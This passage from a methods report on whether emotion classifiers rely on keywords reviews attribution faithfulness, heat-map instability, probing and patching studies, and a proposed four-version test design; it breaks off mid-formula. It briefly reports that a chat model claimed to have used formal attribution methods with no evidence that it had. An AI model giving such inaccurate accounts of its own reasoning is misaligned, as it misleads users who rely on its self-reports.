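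Another remedy is to fill the gaps with plausible words. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) used a language model to do this and found that the resulting texts resembled normal input. The ranking of attribution methods stayed consistent across versions of this approach but changed significantly when the same words were erased or masked instead. A claim that one method is more faithful than another may therefore depend on whether the tester replaces, erases or masks the words.

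Hase and colleagues got a less encouraging result with plausible words. They removed random words in five ways and treated a smaller loss of accuracy as a sign that the text was less strange to the model. Averaging over plausible replacements often lost over 10 points more accuracy than the best method, which was either using the mask token or making the model's attention skip the word. But accuracy is a doubtful measure of strangeness here, because a plausible replacement can change the meaning. For example, the model should change its answer if "happy" replaces "furious". Replacing "furious" with "livid" should leave the answer unchanged, so comprehensiveness will be near zero however much the model relies on emotion words.

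A softer kind of deletion avoids choosing a fixed set of top words. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) proposed hiding information at random, with more of it surviving for words with higher scores. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a flaw in this. If each word survives with a probability equal to its score, a method that gives every word a high score keeps most of the text, so the prediction survives too. They correct for this by raising all of a method's scores to a power α, chosen so that

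(1/m) Σ sᵢ^α = π,

where m is the number of words, sᵢ is the score of word i, and π is the share of words that every method should keep on average. For example, scores of 0.8 and 0.2 keep half the words on average. With α = 2, they become 0.64 and 0.04, and the average falls to 34%. In tests on Llama and Mistral models with this correction, no attribution method was consistently best at preserving the output.

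### Same prediction, different explanation

Heat maps can also change a lot when the text barely changes. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Can We Really Trust Explanations?*, took 500 correctly classified film reviews from each of two datasets and looked for word replacements that kept the predicted label but changed the attribution scores as much as possible. The table shows the effect of replacing one word in the shorter reviews, with BERT as the classifier.

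| Method | Words whose rank changed | Rank correlation | Top five words still in the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 80% | .80 | 3.9 |
| Integrated gradients | 87% | .71 | 3.5 |
| Leave-one-out | 89% | .64 | 3.1 |
| Smoothed gradient | 93% | .55 | 2.9 |
| Gradient times input | 93% | .48 | 2.8 |

(Yang and colleagues call the last method "vanilla gradient", but their formula multiplies the gradient by the word's vector. It is the method that did so badly on planted words in BERT.)

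The first column overstates the problem, because if the last word of a ranking moves to the top, every rank changes even though the other words keep their order. The last column matters more for claims about keywords. It shows that the replacement pushed between one and two words out of the top five on average. Four postgraduates rated how similar the edited reviews were in meaning to the originals, with an average score of about 2.7 out of 3.

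Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2022), in *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers*, ran a similar search on six kinds of model and five datasets. They measured how closely the scores before and after the changes correlated, and how much the top 10%, 30% and 50% of words overlapped. In one film review, they replaced "excitement" with "arousal" and "power" with "wattage". The classifier still rated the review positive with 99% confidence, but the correlation between the scores fell below 0.2. For the two gradient-based methods they tested, no kind of model was clearly more resistant than the others.

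Both studies treat such changes as a failure of the explanation. Ivankay and colleagues argue that similar texts with the same prediction should have similar explanations. But a model can reach the same prediction in different ways. If "livid" replaces "furious" and the classifier hasn't learned the new word, it may still predict anger from the event described, in which case a faithful heat map would have to change.

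Like the adversarial attacks on labels, these searches looked for the worst case, and some of the replacements were poor synonyms. In film reviews, the replacements that Ivankay and colleagues' search made most often included "whopping" for "great" and "wicked" for "bad".

A single heat map is weak evidence, because nearly the same text may produce a quite different one. A tester who wants to claim that a model relies on "furious" should reword the rest of the sentence and check that "furious" still has the highest score. If it drops to sixth place when "schedule" becomes "timetable", the original heat map gives very little support for the claim.

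### When a language model explains itself

Users of a large language model can ask which words led to its answer, as Singh and colleagues did with GPT-4, but the model may not have used the words it lists.

When a chat model is asked for SHAP values, the numbers it gives probably don't come from a SHAP calculation. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) examined how three models explained their decisions about whether two records describe the same thing. None of them ran a formal attribution method. Claude described an informal rule of thumb, ChatGPT-5 claimed to use formal methods with no evidence that it had, and a small Llama model gave a different account from one record to the next.

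One can test a model's explanation of its own answer by checking whether the answer changes as the explanation implies. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, asked ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models to classify a text, edit it as little as possible so that their own answer would change, and then classify the edited text. They used film reviews and inference problems, and measured faithfulness as the share of edits that changed the model's answer. This share rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size. Larger models also edited more of the words that people had marked as evidence.

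Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that larger models are better at finding the evidence behind their own decisions. Their measure doesn't quite show this, because the prompt specified the target label. Any competent writer can turn a positive review into a negative one without knowing how a classifier works. A useful control would check whether a model's edits change its own answers more often than they change other models' answers.

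Their comparison of prompts is more informative. When the models first had to name the main reasons for their answer and then edit those, the edits were smaller and matched the human evidence better. But they also changed the model's answer less often, so by this measure the explanations were less faithful.

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports a more favourable result. Explanations helped both people and other language models predict how a model would answer altered questions, though the benefit depended on how the researchers altered them. An explanation can therefore help people predict a model's behaviour even if it doesn't describe what happened inside the model. To test this for emotions, researchers could show people a model's reasons for labelling "I am furious about this" as anger and ask them to predict its label for "I am not furious any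 more".

Other researchers compare a model's explanations with its attribution scores. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) points out that a model can pass consistency tests even though its decision and explanation depend on different input words. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes training models on explanations built around the word that an attribution method ranks highest. It calls these explanations "pseudo-faithful", which is fair, since any mistakes in the attribution scores end up in the training data.

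### What to report

Someone who uses attribution scores to claim that a classifier relies on emotion words should report at least the following:

1. The exact method and settings, including the output it explains (raw score or probability), the neutral input, the number of altered texts, and how it reduces a gradient to one score.
2. Its success at finding planted words in the same kind of model, for a rule that needs two words as well as for a single word.
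3. Comprehensiveness and erasure sufficiency, with at least two ways of filling the gaps, next to the same figures for random scores. *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings* (2022) found that random scores sometimes beat real methods on text from a new domain, and recommends using a method there only if it does better than random.
4. The results for a whole sample of texts, with correct and incorrect predictions separated, and not just a few striking heat maps.
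5. How much the results vary between training runs, and when someone rewords the texts without changing their meaning for readers.
6. For a language model's own account of its reasons, whether deleting or replacing the words it names changes its answer more than doing the same to other words.

This invented claim meets most of this standard: "In 500 correctly classified angry texts, emotion words accounted for 60% of the LIME score, and their share ranged from 55% to 64% across five training runs. Masking them lowered the predicted probability of anger by 0.45, and replacing them with neutral words lowered it by 0.38. Masking or replacing the same number of random words lowered it by 0.08 and 0.05, respectively." These results would be good evidence that the classifier depends on emotion words in those texts, but not that it depends on them more than readers do.

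## What can measurements inside the model add?

Changing or scoring a word shows how much a model's answer depends on that word, but not what other information the model has extracted from the text. If the model's weights are public, a tester can look for that information in its activations, the numbers it computes between the input and the answer.

A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token, and each layer adds to that list twice. First an attention component brings in information from other tokens, and then a feed-forward component processes the result. In a language model, the list for the last token before the answer determines the answer, so researchers usually measure that list.

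### Probes, patches and knockouts

A probe is a simple classifier that learns to read some property of the text from the activations. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, used probes of the form

ŷ = Wᵀx + b,

where x is the activation at one layer and ŷ contains a score for each emotion. Training adjusts W and b but leaves the model itself alone. If the probe labels new texts correctly, their activations must contain information about the emotion. If it fails, the information may still be there in a form that the probe can't read. In the smallest model Tak and colleagues studied, these probes did poorly on the early layers, but a probe with an extra layer of its own did considerably better.

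Activation patching tests whether the information affects the answer:

1. Run the model on an angry text and store the activation at one layer.
2. Run it on a sad text, but replace the activation at that layer with the stored one.
3. Let the remaining layers finish, and see whether the answer changes from sadness to anger.

A knockout replaces the activation with zeros or random numbers, to see whether the model can still answer without it. Either way, the size of the change in the output indicates which parts of the model matter most, according to *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models* (2026).

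Suppose a classifier computes a number w, which is 1 if the text contains a word for anger, and a number s, which is 1 if the events described would make someone angry. It returns anger whenever w is 1 and ignores s. A probe can still read s perfectly. Patching shows that s has no effect on the label, because copying s from one text into another never changes the label, while copying w can.

Neither method shows where the information comes from. If every angry text in an experiment contains "furious", a probe that seems to detect anger may be detecting the word, and a patch that seems to transfer anger may be transferring the word.

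### Detecting an emotion and naming it

*Whether, Not Which* (Keeman, 2026) used probes on texts without emotion words. The study came out a month before AIPsy-Affect and used an earlier, smaller set of vignettes, with 96 covering eight emotions and 96 neutral controls. One vignette describes a kitchen table set for two, with one plate untouched and a man's photo beside a small urn. For comparison, Keeman took 80 texts with explicit emotion words from crowd-enVENT.

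He tested three open models, Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, which have about 1, 8 and 9 billion parameters. He used the base version of each and the instruct version, which has had extra training in following instructions.

The probes separated emotional vignettes from neutral ones with an AUROC of 1.000, or 0.999 in one model, and reached that level within the first 9 to 38% of the layers. Telling the eight emotions apart was harder. The table gives the AUROC for that task at each model's best layer. For the last two columns, Keeman trained the probe on one set of texts and tested it on the other.

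| Model | With emotion words | Without | Trained with, tested without | Trained without, tested with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B instruct | .999 | .933 | .809 | .924 |
| Llama 1B base | 1.000 | .954 | .852 | .961 |
| Llama 8B instruct | 1.000 | .981 | .925 | .950 |
| Llama 8B base | 1.000 | .988 | .927 | .947 |
| Gemma 9B instruct | 1.000 | .987 | .921 | .956 |
| Gemma 9B base | 1.000 | .989 | .943 | .958 |

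Without emotion words, the scores are 1 to 7% lower, and the drop is smallest for the larger models. An AUROC of .933 means that, on average, about 6 of the 84 vignettes about other emotions score higher for grief than a grief vignette does. At an AUROC of .989, about one does.

Keeman infers that the models have two separate mechanisms. One detects that something emotional is happening without needing emotion words, and the other identifies the emotion and partly depends on those words. The distinction between detecting and naming is useful, and it matches how the small classifier behaved on AIPsy-Affect. But a single mechanism could produce the same scores. Telling grief from seven other emotions takes finer information than telling it from a routine day, so a mechanism that became less precise without emotion words would fail at naming first. A score of 1.000 doesn't rule out a small loss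 of precision, because the task may be too easy to reveal it.

The emotional vignettes are also more vivid than their neutral controls, which Keeman describes as comparatively flat. To check that the probe wasn't detecting vividness, he wrote 24 detailed descriptions of things like watchmaking and tidal flats. The probe for Llama 1B instruct classified none of them as emotional, and the average probability it gave that label was 0.04, compared with 0.999 for the emotional vignettes.

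This rules out vividness alone as the explanation. However, the new texts contain no human stakes or dealings between people, while the flat controls do include people. A probe could therefore reject both kinds of neutral text without detecting emotion, if it added up vividness and human involvement and required a high total. Testing this possibility would require another control, a vivid scene between people in which nothing emotional happens.

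### Does this rule out keyword spotting?

Keeman writes that the findings "falsify the keyword-spotting hypothesis". They are good evidence against one version of that hypothesis, which is that these models represent an emotion only when the text contains a word for it. The best evidence is in the fourth column of the table. A probe that had learned only the difference between words like "furious" and "devastated" should score about .5 on texts without such words, but these probes scored .81 to .94.

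(Keeman makes more of the fifth column. He takes its higher scores as a sign that probes trained without emotion words learn a purer signal. But the texts with emotion words are also easier to classify. In Llama 8B instruct, a probe trained on the vignettes scores 5.0 points less on the other set than that set's own probe, and the loss in the opposite direction is 5.6 points, which is hardly a difference.)

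Words other than emotion keywords can still indicate the emotion, so the transfer doesn't show that the models understand the situations. A language model learns from its training text that "urn" and "grief" occur in similar contexts, so its activations for the two words may well be similar before it combines either with the rest of the sentence. Keeman reports no bag-of-words control, as with AIPsy-Affect.

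The test statistics for AIPsy-Affect in Keeman's later paper allow a rough estimate of how well single words separate the emotional vignettes from the neutral ones. They imply an AUROC of about .69 for VADER, which uses fixed scores for single words. The DistilRoBERTa classifier reaches only .73. A bag-of-words model trained on the vignettes might score higher than both, though a score of 1.000 would be surprising.

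The small number of texts is another problem. Each activation in Llama 1B consists of 2,048 numbers, enough for a linear probe to separate almost any 192 texts, even with random labels. Keeman therefore trained on four fifths of the texts at a time and tested on the rest. But he wrote four vignettes for each combination of emotion and topic, so the training texts nearly always included some from the same combination as the text being tested. The probe could have learned what one author's stories about grief after a death have in common. Leaving out a whole topic at a time would be a harder test.

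Keeman did test whether vignettes about the same emotion have more similar activations than vignettes about different emotions, even when their topics differ. None of the 48 results, one for each emotion in each model, was significant after correction for the number of tests. He estimates that the test had only a 20 to 40% chance of detecting differences of the size he observed, so the results don't show whether the models encode emotions or topics. In four of the six models, the activations also grouped more by whether a text came from the set with emotion words than by its emotion.

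The study is a preprint by a single author at the company Keido Labs. No independent replication seems to have appeared. AIPsy-Affect has twice as many vignettes, but it comes from the same author and reports no new probing results.

A probe can show that information is present in a model without showing that the model's answer depends on it, as Keeman acknowledges. Llama might represent the grief in the kitchen scene perfectly and still answer "joy" if the scene contained the word "cheerful".

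### What the patches transferred

To test what the models use, Keeman copied activations from a model's run on one text into its run on another. This succeeded in 75 to 87.5% of cases at the best layers when both texts contained emotion words, and in 45 to 62.5% when neither did, compared with 12.5% expected by chance.

Keeman then copied activations from texts with emotion words into vignettes without such words. At the best layers, this succeeded for 7 of 8 pairs with the same emotion and for all 17 pairs with different emotions. He concludes that the copied activations carry only a general signal that the text is emotional, and that the model then correctly names the vignette's emotion.

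This conclusion conflicts with Keeman's definition of success, that the answer moves towards the emotion of the source text. By that definition, copying from a rage text into a grief vignette moved the answer towards rage, so the patch carried a specific emotion. His interpretation would make sense only if success meant answering grief. The pairs with the same emotion can't settle this, because both definitions give the same result for them. The claim that patches between different emotions work more reliably rests on one failure among the 8 pairs.

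The choice of layer to patch also matters. Tak and colleagues note that success in the final layers is expected, because the activation there already contains nearly everything that determines the answer. Several of Keeman's best results come from well past the middle of the model, such as layer 26 of 32 and layer 38 of 42. They show that texts with and without emotion words lead to compatible activations shortly before the answer. The model could still have produced those activations through different computations, one for emotion words and one for everything else.

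The knockouts give some support to the idea of two routes, at least in the smallest model. Removing the attention component of one layer in Llama 1B instruct lowered accuracy by 52.5% on texts with emotion words and by 91.7% on the vignettes. Of the model's 16 attention components, 12 lowered accuracy on the vignettes by more than 20% when removed individually, but only one did so on texts with emotion words. Keeman's explanation is that emotion words let the model skip much of the processing it otherwise needs.

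That may be right, but he reports the size of each drop in accuracy without the starting accuracy. If the model got only 20 vignettes right to begin with, losing 5 of them would make a layer count as critical. In the 8 and 9 billion parameter models, hardly any individual attention components were critical for either kind of text, so the contrast may not extend to larger models.

### Earlier studies with emotion words

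Keeman designed his vignettes in response to studies like the one by Tak and colleagues, who examined ten open models using crowd-enVENT. In Llama 1B, their probes stopped improving at about layer 10 of 16, and patching the attention component worked best in layers 9 to 11. When the model had to name the first word of the text instead of the emotion, the important components were in the final layers, so the middle layers seem to do something specific to the emotion task.

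Tak and colleagues also recorded which tokens received the most attention from the last token. Layer 9 was the first layer where these tokens included emotionally important words. Keeman objects that a model that merely passes emotion words on to the answer would show the same pattern.

He is right that the pattern doesn't distinguish the two, but he goes too far in claiming that the texts in crowd-enVENT always name the emotion. Tak and colleagues quote "A housemate came at me with a knife" for fear and "I baked a delicious strawberry cobbler" for pride. A bigger concern is that they analysed only the texts that a model had labelled correctly, about 40% of the corpus for some models. If a model relies on emotion words, the texts it gets right will contain more of them than the rest.

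Attention is weak evidence of what a classifier relies on. *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?* (2020) describes small text classifiers that put more than half of their attention on meaningless filler tokens. In Keeman's analysis, the most attention went to the marker that opens the text, punctuation, and the words "joy" and "sadness" from the examples in the prompt, whether or not the text contained emotion words.

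A further experiment by Tak and colleagues is more relevant to composition. It concerns appraisals, which are judgements about an event, such as how pleasant it was or whether someone else was responsible. They trained probes to predict the writers' own ratings of these, then used the probe for one appraisal to find a direction z in the activations, and shifted the activation along it:

x ← x + βz / ‖z‖,

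where β sets the size of the shift. At layer 9 of Llama 1B, increasing "someone else was responsible" produced more answers of anger, and decreasing it produced more guilt. A lexicon lookup has no place for such a judgement, so this suggests that the model's answer can depend on how it represents the event. But the direction may partly encode anger itself, since the two go together in the data. Tak and colleagues concede that the appraisals may only be correlated with the emotions.

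Reichman and colleagues looked for directions that stand for emotions in general. They took neutral sentences that a previous project had rewritten to express various emotions, averaged the activations over all tokens in each sentence, and found the main directions in which these averages varied. They compared the result with eight human-written datasets in several languages. The average activation for an emotion pointed in much the same direction in the rewritten sentences as in the human-written ones, with a cosine similarity of .83 to .94 (1 means the same direction).

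Rewriting a neutral sentence to sound angry is likely to add angry words, and averaging over all tokens includes the activations of those words. The similarity across languages doesn't rule out an effect of keywords, because a multilingual model can represent "furious" and its Spanish equivalent in similar ways. High cosine similarities can also be misleading. In Keeman's data for Llama 1B instruct, the similarity was .940 for texts about the same emotion and .938 for texts about different emotions.

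*Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) traces the components that let a model write in a given emotional tone and concludes that emotional expression is "not a surface artifact of lexical co-occurrence". That may be true of writing, but a model that can write a convincing angry letter could still classify other people's letters by their keywords.

### A shortcut traced through a classifier

None of these studies traces how a particular word leads a model to a wrong answer. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* does, though for actors' names in film reviews rather than emotion words. The researchers trained GPT-2, a small, old language model, to classify reviews. They added an actor's name to about 0.3% of the training reviews, either a "good" actor who appeared only in positive reviews or a "bad" actor who appeared only in negative ones.

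They then used path patching, a form of activation patching that also controls which later components receive the copied activation. This shows whether a component affects the answer directly or through another one. The name's effect began in the first feed-forward component, which added information to the name's activation. A few attention heads in the last layers then used that information and shifted the answer towards the label associated with the actor. Copying only this path from a review with the bad actor into one with a random name reproduced 57% of the name's effect on positive reviews and 69% on negative ones.

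Finally, they switched off the attention heads that pushed hardest towards a label. The table shows the classifier's accuracy before and after.

| Review and name | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Positive, original name | 82.5 | 82.2 |
| Positive, bad actor | 62.9 | 81.4 |
| Positive, good actor | 97.7 | 89.4 |
| Negative, original name | 72.5 | 73.1 |
| Negative, good actor | 31.6 | 61.8 |
| Negative, bad actor | 88.7 | 74.8 |

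The classifier got most of the negative reviews wrong when they contained a misleading name. Switching off a few attention heads, with no further training, nearly doubled the number it got right. It must therefore already have had much of the information it needed, but the name had overridden the rest of the review.

The same experiment on an emotion classifier could show whether "furious" overrides the rest of a sentence like "I am not furious any more". But the result would be harder to interpret, because an emotion word, unlike an actor's name, should have some influence on the prediction. Switching off the heads that carry that influence would probably cause errors on "I am furious about this".

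### Why a probe can succeed where a classifier fails

Keeman's probes sorted keyword-free vignettes into eight emotions almost perfectly, while the classifier he tested on AIPsy-Affect classified 5.2% of them correctly. The two results are compatible.

The probe results come from language models with billions of parameters. The classifier is far smaller and may never have learned to infer grief from an untouched plate.

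The probes also had an advantage over the classifier. Keeman trained them on vignettes by the same author and with the same eight labels as those in the test. The classifier was trained on Reddit comments but tested on literary prose, and its labels didn't quite match those in the test.

The two scores also differ because AUROC compares a label's probability across texts, whereas accuracy depends on which label has the highest probability for each text. Suppose a classifier gives anger a probability of 30% for every rage vignette and 10% for every other vignette, but always gives neutral more than 50%. Its AUROC for anger is 1 even though it never predicts anger.

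Finally, the classifier may compute the information without using it, as with the number s in the invented example or the sentiment of the reviews with misleading names.

Researchers could check this directly by training a probe on the small classifier's own activations for some of the vignettes, then testing it on vignettes about a topic left out of its training. Keeman reports no such test. If the probe did much better than a bag-of-words model, the activations would contain information about the emotion that the classifier's answers don't reflect. If it did no better, the classifier probably never inferred the emotion.

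## Which combination of experiments would tell the two apart?

Keyword-free text and conflict cases each fail to rule out a different explanation, so a tester needs both kinds of text, written about the same situations and labeled by readers.

The following protocol is this report's own combination of published parts, and nobody seems to have tried it on an emotion classifier. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) recommends testing language models with factorial designs, which cover every mix of the factors being varied. Keeman's matched vignettes already supply two of the four texts that each item needs.

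### One item in four versions

Each item has a target emotion and a word for that emotion. The word is either present or absent, and so is the emotion. Here is a complete item for anger:

| | The writer is angry | The writer isn't angry |
|---|---|---|
| With "furious" | **Agreeing:** I told him I would be furious if he read my diary out in class, and he did. | **Conflict:** I told him I would be furious if he read my diary out in class, and he didn't. |
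| Without "furious" | **Keyword-free:** I told him I would find out if he read my diary out in class, and he did. | **Neutral:** I told him I would find out if he read my diary out in class, and he didn't. |

The rows differ only in "be furious" and "find out", and the columns only in "did" and "didn't". (Some readers may see relief or suspicion in the versions on the right. That doesn't matter as long as they don't see anger.)

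The next table shows what four kinds of classifier should output. The last one has learned to associate "class" with anger, perhaps because its training data contained many complaints about school.

| Classifier | Agreeing | Conflict | Keyword-free | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word spotter | anger | anger | neutral | neutral |
| Sentence reader | anger | neutral | anger | neutral |
| Uses the word but yields to context | anger, more confidently | neutral | anger, less confidently | neutral |
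| Misled by "class" | anger | anger | anger | anger |

The word spotter and the sentence reader differ only on the conflict and keyword-free versions, which are probably the rarest kinds of text in an ordinary test set. A classifier that uses the whole text only when it finds no emotion word would predict anger for everything except the neutral version.

The classifier that lets context override keywords gives the same labels as the one that uses the whole sentence, so their scores are needed to tell them apart. The first classifier's use of "furious" is probably sensible.

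### The effects of the word and the situation

Let s be the classifier's raw score for anger minus its raw score for neutral, so that a positive s favours anger. With A, C, K and N for the agreeing, conflict, keyword-free and neutral versions,

word effect = ½ [(s_A − s_K) + (s_C − s_N)]

situation effect = ½ [(s_A − s_C) + (s_K − s_N)]

interaction = (s_A − s_K) − (s_C − s_N).

The word effect is the average change in the score from adding "furious", and the situation effect is the average change when the event happens. The interaction is how much more the word adds to the score in an angry text than in one that isn't angry. All the scores below are invented.

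| Classifier | A | C | K | N | Word effect | Situation effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word spotter | 4 | 4 | −4 | −4 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Sentence reader | 4 | −4 | 4 | −4 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Yields to context | 5 | −3 | 1 | −4 | 2.5 | 6.5 | 3 |
| Misled by "class" | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bag-of-words model | 5 | −1 | 2 | −4 | 3 | 6 | 0 |

For the classifier that yields to context, "furious" adds 4 points when he read the diary out and only 1 point when he didn't.

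The bag-of-words model in the last row starts at 2, adds 3 for "furious" and subtracts 6 for "didn't". It gets all four versions right without using word order, so this item alone can't rule out a bag-of-words model. Its interaction is 0, and so is the sentence reader's. A clear interaction is therefore evidence that a classifier combines the words, but an interaction of 0 doesn't show whether it does.

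Readers don't produce raw scores, so a comparison with people has to use the share of texts labelled anger. Suppose these are the results for a whole set of items:

| Share labelled anger | A | C | K | N | Word effect | Situation effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readers | 95% | 15% | 75% | 10% | 12.5 points | 72.5 points |
| Classifier | 98% | 65% | 40% | 5% | 59 points | 34 points |

Removing "furious" from the angry texts lowers the readers' score by 20 points and the classifier's by 58, which roughly measures the word's necessity. Adding it to the other texts raises the readers' score by 5 points and the classifier's by 60, which roughly measures its sufficiency. This classifier relies on the word far too much in both respects.

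### Fresh labels for every version

The person who writes an item can only guess how readers will take it, so each version needs its own labels from readers. *Mixed Feelings, Single Polarity* (2026) describes a study in which the same participants judged 50 words, four of them controls, both on their own and in 100 sentences. They used a wheel on which the angle stands for the emotion and the distance from the centre for its intensity. The main measure is how far a participant's judgement of a word moves when the word appears in a sentence.

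Someone who saw two versions of the diary story would notice the edit, so each reader should see only one version of any item, but all four kinds of version over the session. Ten readers per version would be reasonable.

Readers should be able to choose several emotions or none, rate the intensity of each, and say when they are unsure. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) supports these options because it found, in labels for a Hemingway novella and two other datasets, that emotion categories overlap and that some annotators apply labels more broadly than others. Missing answers and explicit abstentions can also look like disagreement. Intensity ratings help separate disagreement about whether a text is angry from disagreement about how angry it is.

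The tester then needs a rule for turning ten answers into one label. *BRIGHTER* (2025), a collection of emotion datasets in 28 languages, counts an emotion as present if at least two annotators give it an intensity of 1 to 3 and the average rating is above a set threshold. With ten readers, a simple majority may be easier to defend. The tester should choose the rule before running the classifier and, like the *BRIGHTER* team, publish the individual answers.

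Having language models label the texts would be cheaper, but their agreement can mislead. If several models rely on the same keywords, they will agree on the conflict cases and all be wrong. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) reports that language models generally agree with one another more than people do. The models agreed most on joy, love and annoyance, while people agreed most on grief, sadness and fear.

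### How much readers agree

Even careful readers disagree about emotions. Troiano and colleagues replaced any emotion word in a description with a gap and had readers choose from twelve emotions and "no emotion". A reader's choice matched the writer's emotion in 50% of pairs and another reader's choice in 52%. Some mismatches were minor. One writer felt surprise at getting a dog for a birthday, and all five readers chose joy. Another writer was proud of putting together an aunt's funeral service, and all five readers chose sadness.

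Readers agree more when the emotion labels are broader. In *Uncovering the Limits of Text-based Emotion Detection* (2021), five readers labelled each text, and on average only 1.81 of them chose the most popular emotion. The average rose to 2.95 when similar emotions counted as one category.

Agreement also depends on how a text conveys the emotion. *Emotion Identification for French in Written Texts* (2024) reports Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement) between an expert and each of two annotators. Kappa was .79 and .67 for emotions that the text names, but .53 and .38 for emotions that the situation only suggests. These figures measure agreement on whether a passage conveys an emotion in that way, not on which emotion it is. Still, readers will probably agree less on the keyword-free versions than on the agreeing ones, and a classifier may do worse on them for the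 same reason.

Kappa can be low even when people often agree. For *Emotion Ratings* (2021), three annotators judged whether sentences were emotional. They were unanimous on more than half of the sentences, but their kappa was only .34. Most of the unanimous answers were "emotional", and agreement on a very common answer raises kappa less.

A classifier can agree with readers more often than readers agree with each other, so agreement between readers isn't a strict upper bound for a classifier, though Troiano and colleagues treat it as a reasonable one. If 70% of readers would choose anger for every text in a set and 30% would choose sadness, two random readers agree 58% of the time. A classifier that always answers anger matches a random reader 70% of the time and the majority of five readers 84% of the time.

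Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, tried to estimate the real limit for GoEmotions. If p(y) is the share of all possible raters who would choose label y for a text, then no classifier can have an error below

1 − max p(y)

when one random rater decides the correct answer. The three or so raters per comment are too few to estimate p(y) well. With the labels merged into seven, the estimated minimum error ranged from .258 to .391, depending on the method. A public RoBERTa classifier had an error of .388. By the highest estimate it has nothing left to gain, and by the lowest it has a good deal. Inoshita therefore claims only that at least about a third of its errors are unavoidable.

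For the four-version test, the tester can simply split the ten readers into two groups of five, use one group's majority answer as the correct label, and score the other group's majority answer as if it were a classifier's. Inoshita splits the raters similarly, so that the same answers don't both set the limit and test it. If the second group scores 94% on agreeing versions and 86% on conflict versions, a classifier that falls from 94% to 84% has lost only 2 points more than the readers.

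A tester should report agreement both with and without the items that readers find hard, because those may be the ones on which classifiers and readers differ most. Wilson, Wiebe and Hoffmann (2009), in *Recognizing Contextual Polarity*, had two annotators label expressions in news articles as positive, negative, both or neutral. The annotators agreed on 82% of the expressions, and on 90% after the team excluded the 18% on which at least one annotator was unsure.

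### Controls

The tester should run the whole test on a bag-of-words model trained on the same data as the classifier. If that model gets most of the conflict and keyword-free versions right, the tester has to write better versions.

To check that the test can also detect a word spotter, the tester can train a copy of the classifier on examples in which a planted word always comes with the label "anger". When that word replaces "furious" in the test sentences, the copy should show the word spotter's pattern. If it doesn't, either the copy hasn't learned the shortcut or the test is too weak to find it.

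The four versions should be about equally fluent. "I told him I would find out" is as ordinary as "I told him I would be furious", but "I told him I would be purple" would confuse people and classifiers. A language model can provide a rough check by showing whether one version is much less probable per word than the others. Readers can also rate how natural each version sounds.

Versions without the emotion word must not contain a substitute for it. Bommana and colleagues' list of banned terms for CHIARO is a good start, because it covers more than emotion words. Of its 71 entries, 22 describe expressions, gestures or manner, such as "tight jaw" and "glares". Additional words are banned for particular emotions, such as "sobs" for sadness. But the main list lacks "livid" and "outraged", so a tester should also check the texts against a larger lexicon.

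Finally, the test needs another set of conflict cases that don't use negation. Every conflict in the diary item depends on "didn't", so a classifier might fail only because it is bad at negation. The other set could use word order, as in "My sister is furious and I am delighted" and "My sister is delighted and I am furious". This would also identify a bag-of-words model, which would give both sentences the same label because they contain the same words.

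The type of conflict can greatly affect the result, as it did in the two tests of the word-overlap shortcut. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* found that words with a stronger usual meaning interfered more with the new meaning a prompt gave them, but this relationship was much weaker, and not statistically significant, when the new meaning was the opposite of the old one. Both sets should therefore include strong words such as "furious" and milder ones such as "annoyed". If a classifier returns the keyword's emotion on both sets, keyword reliance is a much better explanation than trouble with negation.

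### Where attribution fits in

Attribution scores are useful for choosing which words to test. The work could go in this order:

1. Run an attribution method on a few hundred ordinary texts, and list the words with the highest average scores for each label. The method should already have found planted words in the same kind of model.
2. Write four-version items for the emotion words on the list. For other words, such as "class", write pairs with and without the word.
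3. Collect the readers' labels and fix the analysis.
4. Run the classifier and the controls.
5. Use interaction scores to check how the classifier reached its answers.

Without the first step, a tester might spend months testing "furious" and never learn that the classifier depends on "class". All four versions of the diary item get the same label, which would show that something is wrong but not which word is responsible.

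The last step needs no new texts for the diary item, since the interaction score between "furious" and "didn't" equals the item's interaction with the sign reversed. For the classifier that uses context, the score is −3, because "didn't" removes 3 of the 4 points that "furious" would otherwise add. If a classifier gets the labels right but shows no interaction, its predictions for the sentences about the sisters should show whether it uses word order.

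### How many items?

The main comparison is between the agreeing and conflict versions of the same items. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, describe McNemar's test as the standard one for paired results. They use it to compare two classifiers on the same texts, but it works equally well for one classifier on two versions of each item. Let b be the number of items on which the classifier gets only the agreeing version right, and c the number on which it gets only the conflict version right. The test statistic is

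χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c),

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Items with both versions right or both wrong don't count. If b is 20 and c is 6 in a set of 140 items, accuracy has dropped by 10 points and χ² is 7.5.

To plan a test, one needs the number of items that would reveal a real drop most of the time, usually 80%. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a formula for this. If p₁ and p₂ are the expected accuracies on the two versions, and ρ is the correlation between getting one version right and getting the other right, then

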